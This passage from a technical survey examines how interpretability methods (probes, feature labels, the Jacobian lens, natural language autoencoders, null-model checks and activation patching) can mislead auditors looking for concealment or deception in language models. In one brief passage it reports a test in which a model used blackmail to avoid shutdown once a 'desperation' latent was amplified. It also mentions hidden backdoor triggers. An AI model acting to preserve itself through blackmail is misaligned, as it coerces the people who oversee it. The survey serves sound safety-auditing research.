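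Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that, by Shannon's measure, no activation can contain more information about a property than the input text did. But usable information can increase with processing, as it does when someone decrypts a message. A network could therefore make grammar easier to read at a later layer than at an earlier one, even though the sentence already determined it, and a probe can measure that difference.

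*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative", but its definition leaves the choice of observer open. For a claim about what the model itself uses, the relevant observer is the rest of the network, which may be able to extract more information than a linear probe, or less than a large MLP.

### A map of a maze

The choice of probe can determine whether a model appears to be pursuing a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on mazes written as text, ranging from 7×7 to 15×15 cells. The model had to reach a goal square one step at a time, and about 87% of its steps were optimal. A wrong step could mean that the model wasn't aiming for the goal, or that it was but represented the maze incorrectly. The researchers tried to distinguish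 these explanations by decoding the model's own map of the maze.

Arghal and colleagues recorded residual-stream activations at the last tokens of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and used layer 15 for their main results. They attached the coordinates of one cell to each activation and trained a probe to predict that cell's contents: the agent, the goal, a wall, open space, or padding outside a smaller maze. Predicting every cell produced a map. On 11×11 mazes, a linear probe got 39.1% of cells right, and an MLP with 1,024 hidden units got 75.7%. They concluded that the model encodes a coarse map nonlinearly. The MLP's maps were blurred, with several cells marked as the goal around its true position, and many walls were missing. After the model had reasoned, accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%.

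The researchers then took the most probable agent and goal cells from each MLP map and worked out the best moves on it. On average, 82.5% of the model's actions were optimal on the decoded map. Of the actions that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. This average ranged from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in sparse ones. Arghal and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the model's failures to a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

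The real maze, however, explains more of the model's actions (87%) than the decoded map that is meant to represent its beliefs (82.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that picking one cell for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps explained more actions than the real maze. But allowing more candidates also makes more actions count as optimal, whatever the model believes.

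Their appendix reports the reverse comparison. On 15×15 mazes, 60.1% of the steps wrong in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map, and 61.1% of the steps wrong on the decoded map were optimal in the real maze. An inaccurate copy of the maze unrelated to the model's beliefs would also make some wrong steps look optimal, because there are only four moves and often two of them are optimal. The 57.9% would be more informative if compared with the figure for maps with the same amount of random error.

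### A verdict that depends on the MLP

All these comparisons used the MLP's maps. The linear probe's map got most cells wrong, so a researcher who had only that probe would have had no believable map to explain the model's mistakes. The verdict "goal-directed but mistaken" therefore depends on using an MLP as the probe.

The way the researchers posed the question would have made the linear probe fail anyway, so its failure shouldn't be treated as a discovery about the model. In a later study of the same mazes, *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) note that a linear probe that receives a cell's coordinates as extra inputs can't adjust how it reads the activation to suit that cell. Suppose a corridor has two cells, 0 and 1, and the activation stores the goal's position as a plain number. The probe receives this number and the queried cell's number, and must classify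 whether they match. The answer is yes for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and no for the other two cases, which is XOR with the answers swapped. The best linear probe gets only three of the four cases right, even though the position is stored as a plain number.

Two linear probes, one for each cell, would make no mistakes. The Othello researchers used a separate probe for each square, which *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls a "bag of linear probes". The 39.1% therefore doesn't show that GPT-OSS-20B stores its map nonlinearly. It also doesn't discredit the MLP's map, since the MLP may have needed its extra power mainly to match cells with positions. Running the same MLP on an untrained copy of the network, as in the Othello work, would help to show how much of the map the MLP worked out for itself.

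Arghal and colleagues also probed for the distance to the goal, which involves no queried cell. The two probe classes performed similarly on this task. Before reasoning, the linear probe was off by 3.40 steps on average and the MLP by 3.16. We would expect such similar errors if the matching had caused much of the gap on the maps.

### Decoding the plan, and changing it

The researchers were more careful about the strength of the probe when they looked for plans. They trained small transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. These decoders had to output all ten moves at once, so that an early guess could not shape the later ones. The 2-layer decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the model had reasoned, and 66.5% of the time from activations afterward. For predicting all five of the first moves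 correctly, the activations from before reasoning gave the better result, at 7.3%. Random guessing would get 0.1%, but a decoder could beat that by guessing one move and repeating it down a corridor.

Arghal and colleagues argue that if the decoders were solving the mazes themselves, the largest should have done best, but the 4-layer decoder was not consistently better than the smaller ones. This is only weak evidence that the decoders weren't solving the mazes, because they were trained on just 3,000 trajectories, and a larger network can do worse on new examples by memorising more of its training data.

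The team also tried interventions. They replaced activations with ones from a maze in which the agent or the goal had moved, so that a different action was now correct. In 456 runs that changed a single layer, the model's action never changed. Replacing activations at all layers at once did change it, but only at the tokens that spelled out the maze or at the one just before the answer. Changing every layer at the maze's own tokens is close to giving the model another maze. The experiment confirms that the model uses the maze, but it doesn't show that the model uses the map the MLP decoded at the end of the prompt. (Failed interventions have several possible explanations, as with the "deception" latents in *The Secret Agenda*.)

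### Where to put the probe

Dimofte and colleagues asked whether researchers could predict where a probe would succeed before training one. They listed words about direction, including translations such as "derecha", and used the Jacobian lens to calculate the total probability an activation gives to those words. They call the logarithm of this total "loudness".

Loudness predicted probe accuracy well in GPT-OSS-20B. A linear probe for the next move, trained on random positions in the model's reasoning, scored 75.1% at the loudest positions and 65.5% at random ones, where chance was 25%. The pattern held when Dimofte and colleagues removed the direction words and their neighbours. The loudness of words about the maze's layout did not predict the direction probes' accuracy. Position mattered more than layer, since accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, while loud positions beat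 random ones at every layer tested. The lens could not replace the probe, because it named the direction correctly only 26.6% of the time at the loudest layer.

Dimofte and colleagues also repeated the map probe at tokens within the reasoning. Linear probes stayed near chance, and MLP probes scored between 40% and 47%. They treat this as inconclusive, partly because the model can still attend to the maze in the prompt and has little need to represent the whole layout at later tokens. But a team that had probed only there might have reported that the model has hardly any map, and would have had no basis for calling the model's errors reasonable. Loudness could help a team avoid probing at a bad position, though someone still has to decide which words express what the team is looking for.

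### What the examples teach

The training data determine which property a probe learns, whatever the researcher calls it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished a spatial task from a logical one at every depth of the model Chameleon-7B. The spatial task used words such as "left" and "forward", and the logical task used "True" and "and", so the probe could have distinguished them by vocabulary alone.

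One remedy, proposed in *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), is to compare every probe score with a floor, the score achievable from simple facts about the input, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. In Othello, knowing who placed each disc, without working out any flips, is enough to classify squares as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy. The linear colour probe's 74% is below that floor, so it offers no evidence that the network tracks the board. The "mine" and "yours" probe scored 99% against a floor of 81%.

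Garg applied the same test to published probes that infer a user's age, gender, education and social class from a chatbot's activations. The probes scored 94% to 98%, but a classifier that only counted words and phrases in the conversation scored 92% to 98%. The conversations came from role-play intended to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't show whether the model represents them. Probes for truth did better in tests across datasets. After training on comparisons of numbers, they classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with 97% accuracy, while a text classifier trained the same way scored 49%. The probes therefore closed (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap between the text classifier's accuracy and 100%.

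Some researchers now routinely run checks like these. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that sees only the text and with probes trained on shuffled labels. Shuffling wouldn't have exposed the problem with Chameleon, because vocabulary doesn't predict random labels either.

An auditor who trained a probe for concealment would face the same difficulty. If every example of concealment came from a spy story and every other example came from an office email, "concealment" and "spy story" would have identical labels, and the probe could learn either one. Testing it on held-out examples from the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem. The auditor could detect it by testing the probe on emails whose writers conceal something and on spy stories in which nobody does.

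## How features get their labels

Researchers name a probe before training it, but they have to label neurons and latents afterwards, and there are far too many to label by hand. Neuronpedia, a public database of model internals, reported on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that a November 2026 release covered 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

### The usual procedure

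Labelling usually takes three steps. Software searches a large collection of text for the passages on which a unit is most active, and a person or a language model describes what those passages have in common. A scorer, usually another language model, then uses the description to predict where the unit will be active in new text. The description scores well if the predictions match the real activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces the automated version to 2023 work by Bills and colleagues on neurons in GPT-2.

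Each step depends on an assumption. The corpus has to contain whatever the unit responds to. Reading only the passages that activate the unit most strongly assumes that it represents the same thing at every activation strength. The labeller can only suggest concepts it already has, and the scorer has to interpret the label as the labeller did.

Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 tokens, of which 100 occur in lies, including the 20 on which it fires most strongly. A labeller who sees only those 20 will write "lying", which fits all of them but only 10% of the tokens on which the latent fires. The other 900 might come from fiction, sales talk and apologies.

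The label is somewhat informative. If 2,000 of the million tokens occur in lies, a random token has a 0.2% chance of being in one, and a token on which the latent fires has a 10% chance, which is fifty times higher. But nine out of ten firings are false alarms, and the latent misses 1,900 of the 2,000 tokens in lies. If an auditor raised the threshold so that only the top 20 firings counted, there would be no false alarms on this corpus, but the latent would detect only 1% of the tokens in lies.

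Whether scoring exposes the problem depends on which firings the scorer has to predict. If the test mixes the 20 strongest passages with random text, the label "lying" will score very well. If it samples all the firings evenly, the label will be wrong about 90% of them. A score based on squared errors gives extra weight to strong firings. If the top 20 have a value of 10 and the other 980 a value of 1, the squares add up to 2,000 for the top 20 and 980 for the rest. A description that predicts the strong firings perfectly and misses all the weak ones still accounts for about two thirds of the combined total.

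Tigges and colleagues found that removing most weak firings did little harm to a model's predictions, which is a reason to ignore them. But an auditor may wrongly apply a label written for a feature's 20 strongest firings when using a threshold low enough to include all 1,000.

Some newer systems have the same problem. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a method that injects a latent's direction into a language model, which then completes the phrase "The target concept is". The model learns from reference labels, which a language model checks against passages where each latent activates most strongly. The label "lying" would pass that check on all 20 examples.

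### The same unit on different text

A label can also fail because the corpus was too narrow. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the apparent meaning of a unit in BERT, an early language model from Google, changed with the dataset. In a dataset of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated unit 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, briefcase or coat.

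Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set contained top-activating or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for units, 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Nobody expects a random direction to mean anything, so the 82% shows how easily this procedure produces meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space, where each dataset occupies its own region and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction within one dataset are therefore often close to each other and tend to share a topic.

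The "neurons" in the BERT experiment were entries in the vector that BERT's final layer produces, not hidden units of an MLP. There is little reason to expect these entries to form a special basis, so it isn't surprising that they did no better than random directions. The experiment is weak evidence against MLP neurons, but the risk it revealed in relying on a single dataset applies to any unit.

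### Reading a unit by its effects

Researchers can also label a unit by its effect on the model's output. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which predict a particular next token may avoid the dataset illusion, since they are likely to promote the same token whatever the context. The "John" neuron, which fires on unrelated inputs but adds the same word to the output, fits this argument. Researchers often get these labels from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to an earlier activation or direction and lists the tokens it promotes.

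Even a label that draws on both inputs and outputs can fail to show whether a feature affects the model's answer. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass. Two latents for "green" fired, both from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. They had similar top passages and promoted tokens, but suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

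The two latents fed different latents in later layers. The one with no effect was connected mainly to latents for programmers' colour codes. The researchers therefore expected it to affect answers about these codes. When they suppressed it and asked for the code for green, the model gave the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group using different kinds of information. A score of 0 means the latent that affected the answer always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

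| Information about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top passages | 0.457 |
| Top passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top passages and later latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual evidence for a label thus picked out the latent that mattered barely better than guessing would. The researchers tested only ten groups, each made up of latents that look alike, so the scores would probably be better for latents in general. But auditors meet hard cases like these. In a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, several latents seemed to be about desperation. Amplifying one of them led the model to blackmail, and amplifying the others didn't. Goel and colleagues think the effective latent concerns acting on desperation and the others concern discussing it.

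### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that directions mean the same thing in every layer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to avoid this assumption. A small change to an activation at layer ℓ affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. For small changes the effect is roughly proportional to the change, so a table of slopes, called a Jacobian, can describe it. The researchers average these slopes over token positions and a thousand prompts:

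J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and positions with t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, norm rescales the vector, W_U converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

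Averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in a particular context. It can also hide effects, because a direction that raises the score for "yes" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half has an average effect of zero, even though it changes the score in every context. The lens also depends on the vocabulary, because it has one direction per token and many concepts need several tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of readout to longer phrases, but it can score only phrases that are among the candidates.

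A good score doesn't guarantee a useful list. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a version of the lens that came out ahead at 7 of 11 layers. Only nine different tokens reached the top of its lists, and all were generic filler. The paper lists this as one of its own mistakes. This version of the lens had picked up a few unusually large coordinates in GPT-2 instead of anything about the prompts.

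### Descriptions in free text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can describe activations in whole sentences. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. Training rewards the verbalizer when a second copy, the reconstructor, can rebuild the activation closely from that description. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached between 0.6 and 0.8 with three Claude models.

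This objective does not require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled descriptions. The team therefore first trained both copies on guesses from Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages and wrote down what a language model reading them must be "thinking about". The descriptions thus begin as one model's expectations about another, and it is an empirical question how far later training replaces those expectations with what is in the activation.

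*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by changing the guesses. When every guess ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, training removed the demand in fewer than 100 of its roughly 780 steps. Training was much worse at removing falsehoods. An NLA that started from deliberately false guesses scored 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. One likely reason is that the last paragraph of a description usually quotes the final token correctly. An NLA trained on that paragraph alone scored 0.67.

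These results come from one fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did better. Its claims about themes were plausible 64% of the time, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. But its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, so the score is a poor guide to whether the claims are true.

Šekrst and Geld make the general point that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Denamganaï (2026) proves a version of this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. If a verbalizer always wrote "dog" for "cat" and "cat" for "dog", and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstruction would be just as good, but human readers would mistake each animal for the other. So even a perfect reconstruction score can't guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

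### Activation or expectation?

There is good evidence that the descriptions contain information from the activation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model did better when it read descriptions of four to eight activations than when it read the text. The verbalizer was never given the text, so the information about each writer in its descriptions had to come from the activations.

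Another test used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions included the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizers came from the original models, which had no such training, so they couldn't have learned the word from it. However, they might have inferred it from the hints, since a description of the sea and sails would suggest "ship".

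Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer reads activations correctly, because the word "mouse" came from the researchers.

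A description of a model's activations may well come from the describing model's own knowledge instead. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT. On a standard set of factual questions, Llama 3 averaged 64% both with LIT and when it saw only the input text, so the test couldn't show that activations contributed anything.

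Li and colleagues then trained a model on biographies of invented people. When each person's country matched their name, LIT recovered it 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when the facts were shuffled so that names no longer helped, which showed that LIT had mostly been inferring the country from the name. The researchers also taught the describing model facts about fictional people that the target model had never learned. A faithful method should have recovered none of these facts, but LIT's scores averaged 27% across the six kinds of fact, compared with 24% when both models knew the facts.

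NLAs train on activations for much longer and may depend less on such knowledge, but the problem can still arise. In one of Fraser-Taliante and colleagues' audits, the target model had trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in AI training. NLA descriptions sometimes named the study, although the text used to train the NLA never mentioned it. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the study. The descriptions are good evidence that the target had learned about the study, but weaker evidence that the particular activations represented it. A verbalizer copied from a version of the target that was not trained on the documents would better test whether the activations represented the study.

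### Scoring against near misses

Recent work scores descriptions more strictly by comparing close alternatives. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give the example of "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only a loan fits both. Their measure compares the probability that a judge gives the right answer after reading the correct description with the probability after reading the description of a near twin:

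separation = log \[p(answer | correct description) / p(answer | twin's description)\]

The separation is log 4, or about 1.39, if the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and 0 if the descriptions don't distinguish the cases. In three training runs, the average separation rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4, so the descriptions became more specific.

The descriptions also became less reliable as reconstruction improved, with more unsupported claims and badly written passages. In four NLAs released by Anthropic, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of claims. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". The 75% isn't quite an error rate for claims about the model, because a claim that correctly stated a secret word would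 also count as unsupported if the text never mentioned the word.

Denamganaï had a language model judge rank true accounts of conversations against false ones that changed one or two claims. A score of 0% means the judge did no better than with mismatched evidence, and 100% means a perfect ranking. The judge scored 12% with descriptions of Qwen's activations, about 25% with descriptions of Gemma's, and between 92% and 100% with the transcripts. Descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, so they are more useful for suggesting what a passage is about than for settling a disputed detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise recommend reading descriptions for themes, especially ones that recur across neighbouring tokens.

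### What better scoring can and can't catch

Sampling the whole range of activations would reveal the problem with the "lying" label, and testing on a second dataset would show when a label holds only for Quora questions. Interventions can distinguish two "green" latents that look alike. A judge with access to the text can also reduce false claims about it. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalised false ones during the last 50 steps of training, and accuracy improved substantially. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, since such descriptions are less likely to be false.

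Claims about the model's own processing are harder to score because the text doesn't show whether they are true, but researchers can sometimes find out by experiment. Denamganaï ran models with and without a hint to see whether the hint had caused their answers. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether it had, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. This kind of test can catch an omission only if researchers already suspect what is missing.

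A label can be wrong however high its score. It can name the wrong one of two properties that always occur together in the available text, as with the probe trained on spy stories. If the labeller and the scorer both count bluffing at poker as lying, they will agree and the score will be high, even if an auditor uses "lying" more narrowly.

A different problem arises when a latent responds to a property that is useful to the model but that people have never named. If "persuasion" covers 40% of the latent's firings and every other available label covers less, the procedure will choose "persuasion". The low score shows that the label is poor but doesn't reveal a better one, and a researcher could easily conclude that the latent is polysemantic. If an existing word covered 95% of the firings, the score would be high and the remaining 5% would look like noise. The J-lens can't name the property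 either if no token stands for it. An NLA could describe it in a roundabout way, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put some of the information in its activations into words. Their example is a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which other methods can detect even when the model can't state it.

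## Checking that a finding comes from the model and not from the method

An artefact is a result that a method would produce whether or not the model had the property in question. Bolukbasi and colleagues found one in BERT when their annotators saw patterns for random directions about as often as for BERT's units. Researchers can check for artefacts by applying a method to a null model, a system known to lack the property. If the method gives the same result for the null model, that result is weak evidence that the real model has the property.

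### Dead salmons

The best-known null model is a dead salmon that neuroscientists put in a brain scanner in 2009. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling, as a post from Stanford Law School recounts. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the task. These were false alarms caused by the number of tests. A scan divides a brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. If each test has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, 15,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 15.

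Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many findings in their field come from the method and not from the model. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, can still look plausible when the classifier's weights are random. Researchers have also trained accurate probes on randomised networks, and found interpretable latents, circuits and whole algorithms in them. Correcting for the number of tests wouldn't remove most of these results. Méloux and colleagues mainly attribute them to non-identifiability, meaning that several explanations fit the evidence equally well but the method reports only one.

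They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which researchers infer from limited data and may get wrong. Anyone who offers one has to decide which questions about the network it should answer, which explanations to consider, and how to measure error. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. For a linear probe, the questions are the labels of the examples, the candidate explanations are linear functions, and D counts wrong answers. Researchers should report how large the error is, how much the explanation changes when they repeat the analysis, and whether it does better than stated alternatives. If the alternative is a random network, they can run the method on many random networks and calculate

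p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If a probe scores 85% on the trained network and 3 of 100 random networks also reach 85%, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below the usual limit of 0.05 if none of them reaches the trained network's score.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT with probes for whether a film review was positive. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT, although the gap grew in later layers. With probes for parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers can still contain information about grammar, because much of it is already present in the words and remains after they pass through random layers. Comparison with a random network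 would probably also have revealed if the Chameleon-7B probe was telling two tasks apart by their vocabulary.

The choice of null model determines what the comparison can show. In a third test, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Probes on the word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, accounted for about 45% of the variation. The null model kept these trained embeddings but randomised the layers after them. Probes on its activations accounted for about 38%, and probes on the final trained layers did significantly better than that. This comparison shows only what the trained layers added to the location information already in the trained embeddings.

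### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the corresponding test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made three random versions of each. The first had the weights from before training. The second had all its weights replaced with random ones that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was made the same way, but kept the trained matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. As a control that should fail, they also ran the trained model on random vectors instead of tokens, with a new vector each time a token appeared.

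They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each version and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated it. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

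The best reply is that the SAEs found real structure, because a random network preserves structure in its input. Suppose the vector for a word is 3d₁ + 2d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are two directions out of many. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives 3Wd₁ + 2Wd₂, which is still a sum of two directions with the same coefficients. An SAE that learns Wd₁ has found a direction that is present in the activations, and a description such as "fires on the word Paris" may be true. On this reply, the artefact is the further claim that the network learned the concept.

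Heap and colleagues make this reply themselves, but their toy experiments suggest that it is incomplete. When they fed unstructured noise into a small random MLP, they could describe its outputs almost as sparsely as its outputs for structured data. Random layers may therefore create some of the sparsity that SAEs are trained to find, as well as preserving sparsity already in the input. They don't settle which effect matters more in language models.

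Heap and colleagues also found that the range of tokens a latent fires on does distinguish trained networks from random ones. Latents from random networks tended to fire on one token or a few at every depth, while those from trained models fired on a wider range in later layers, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract than words. The researchers therefore conclude only that a good average description score doesn't show that SAEs have found something in a trained model, not that SAEs find nothing there.

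An auditor whose "concealment" latent has an excellent score should check whether it fires on words such as "secret" and "hide". If it does, a similar latent might also be found in an untrained network. In the Mythos Preview episode, the latents for evasion and secrecy fired when the text mentioned neither, which is much harder to explain as a response to particular words.

### Many explanations for one small network

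Even if a finding depends on training, another explanation may fit the trained network equally well. For example, there are two natural ways to compute the exclusive-or of a and b. A network can check that at least one of them is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can check whether either one is 1 while the other is 0. Both methods always give the same answer, so researchers could only tell which one a network uses by looking inside it.

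In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it, and 85 circuits still gave every answer correctly. They found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total.

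One neuron can have several interpretations. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs outputs 0 when both are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. A researcher who counts any output above 0.5 as "on" will call the neuron an OR gate, and one who counts only outputs above 1.5 will call it an AND gate.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started with two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for groups of neurons that behaved under intervention exactly as the algorithm's variables would. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. When the researchers varied the width of the hidden layers, the number of explanations grew quickly:

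| Neurons per hidden layer | Median explanations, starting from circuits | Median explanations, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

These counts overstate the disagreement, because explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons count as incompatible. Still, two different algorithms fit perfectly however the explanations are counted. It's less clear how far the result applies to language models. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, up to about four gates, and a language model has far more than four tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers.

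Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless hold that a network's own internal steps are the one true explanation of its behaviour, and that a faithful account has to match those steps as well as the outputs. This standard would exclude a circuit if deleting the rest of the network changes the circuit's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that someone who believes in a single true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

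### What an intervention can settle

The obvious way to look for that evidence is to intervene on the model. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that being able to manipulate something is a good reason to believe it exists, and many interpretability researchers reason the same way.

Méloux and colleagues give a simple case in which an intervention decides between explanations. A network copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The network still gives every answer correctly if either unit is deleted, so A alone or B alone could seem to explain its behavior. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because both have one unit. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. Someone who thought only B mattered would have predicted 0. Only the explanation that includes both units predicts all such results.

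The same network shows why a failed intervention proves little. Switching A off changes nothing because B still carries the signal. Language models have such backup pathways, which could be one reason patching a single layer never changed the model's action in the maze experiments.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

A successful intervention can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) examined patches along a single direction v in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Such a patch changes the reading along v to its value from another run and leaves everything else alone:

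patched activation = original activation + (other reading − original reading) × v

Their toy network has three hidden numbers. It copies its input to the first and the third, leaves the second at 0, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number is disconnected because nothing later uses it. The second is dormant because it would affect the output if it changed, but it stays at 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

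An input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1) and the output 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and the output 5. Suppose a researcher patches the first run along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), using the reading from the second. The readings are 0.71 and 3.54, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if this direction carried the input. But the patch used a difference in the disconnected first number to raise the dormant second number from 0 to 2. If the researcher instead copies both of these numbers in full from the second run into the first, the activation is (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

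The 2024 conference version, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and break off just as John gives something to the other person, so the right answer is "Mary". The researchers used training to find one direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. Patching along the best direction in one MLP layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole layer removed none of it. When the researchers dropped the disconnected part of the direction, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream did much better, switching the model's answer 74.8% of the time, and 63.1% of the time without its disconnected part.

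Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the search method, objected to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The MLP direction switched the answer at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. They also argued that the test of dropping the disconnected part is unsound, because it rejects even the third number in the toy network, the agreed right answer. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

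The calculation is correct, but its result depends on the length of the remaining part. If a researcher rescales (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, the output reaches 5, and the same happens with the misleading direction. The test therefore rejects both directions without rescaling and accepts both with it. So Wu and colleagues are right that this test alone can't identify an illusion, at least in the toy network. A more direct sign of the problem is that no input could have produced (3, 2, 1), because every ordinary input gives an activation of the form (x, 0, x).

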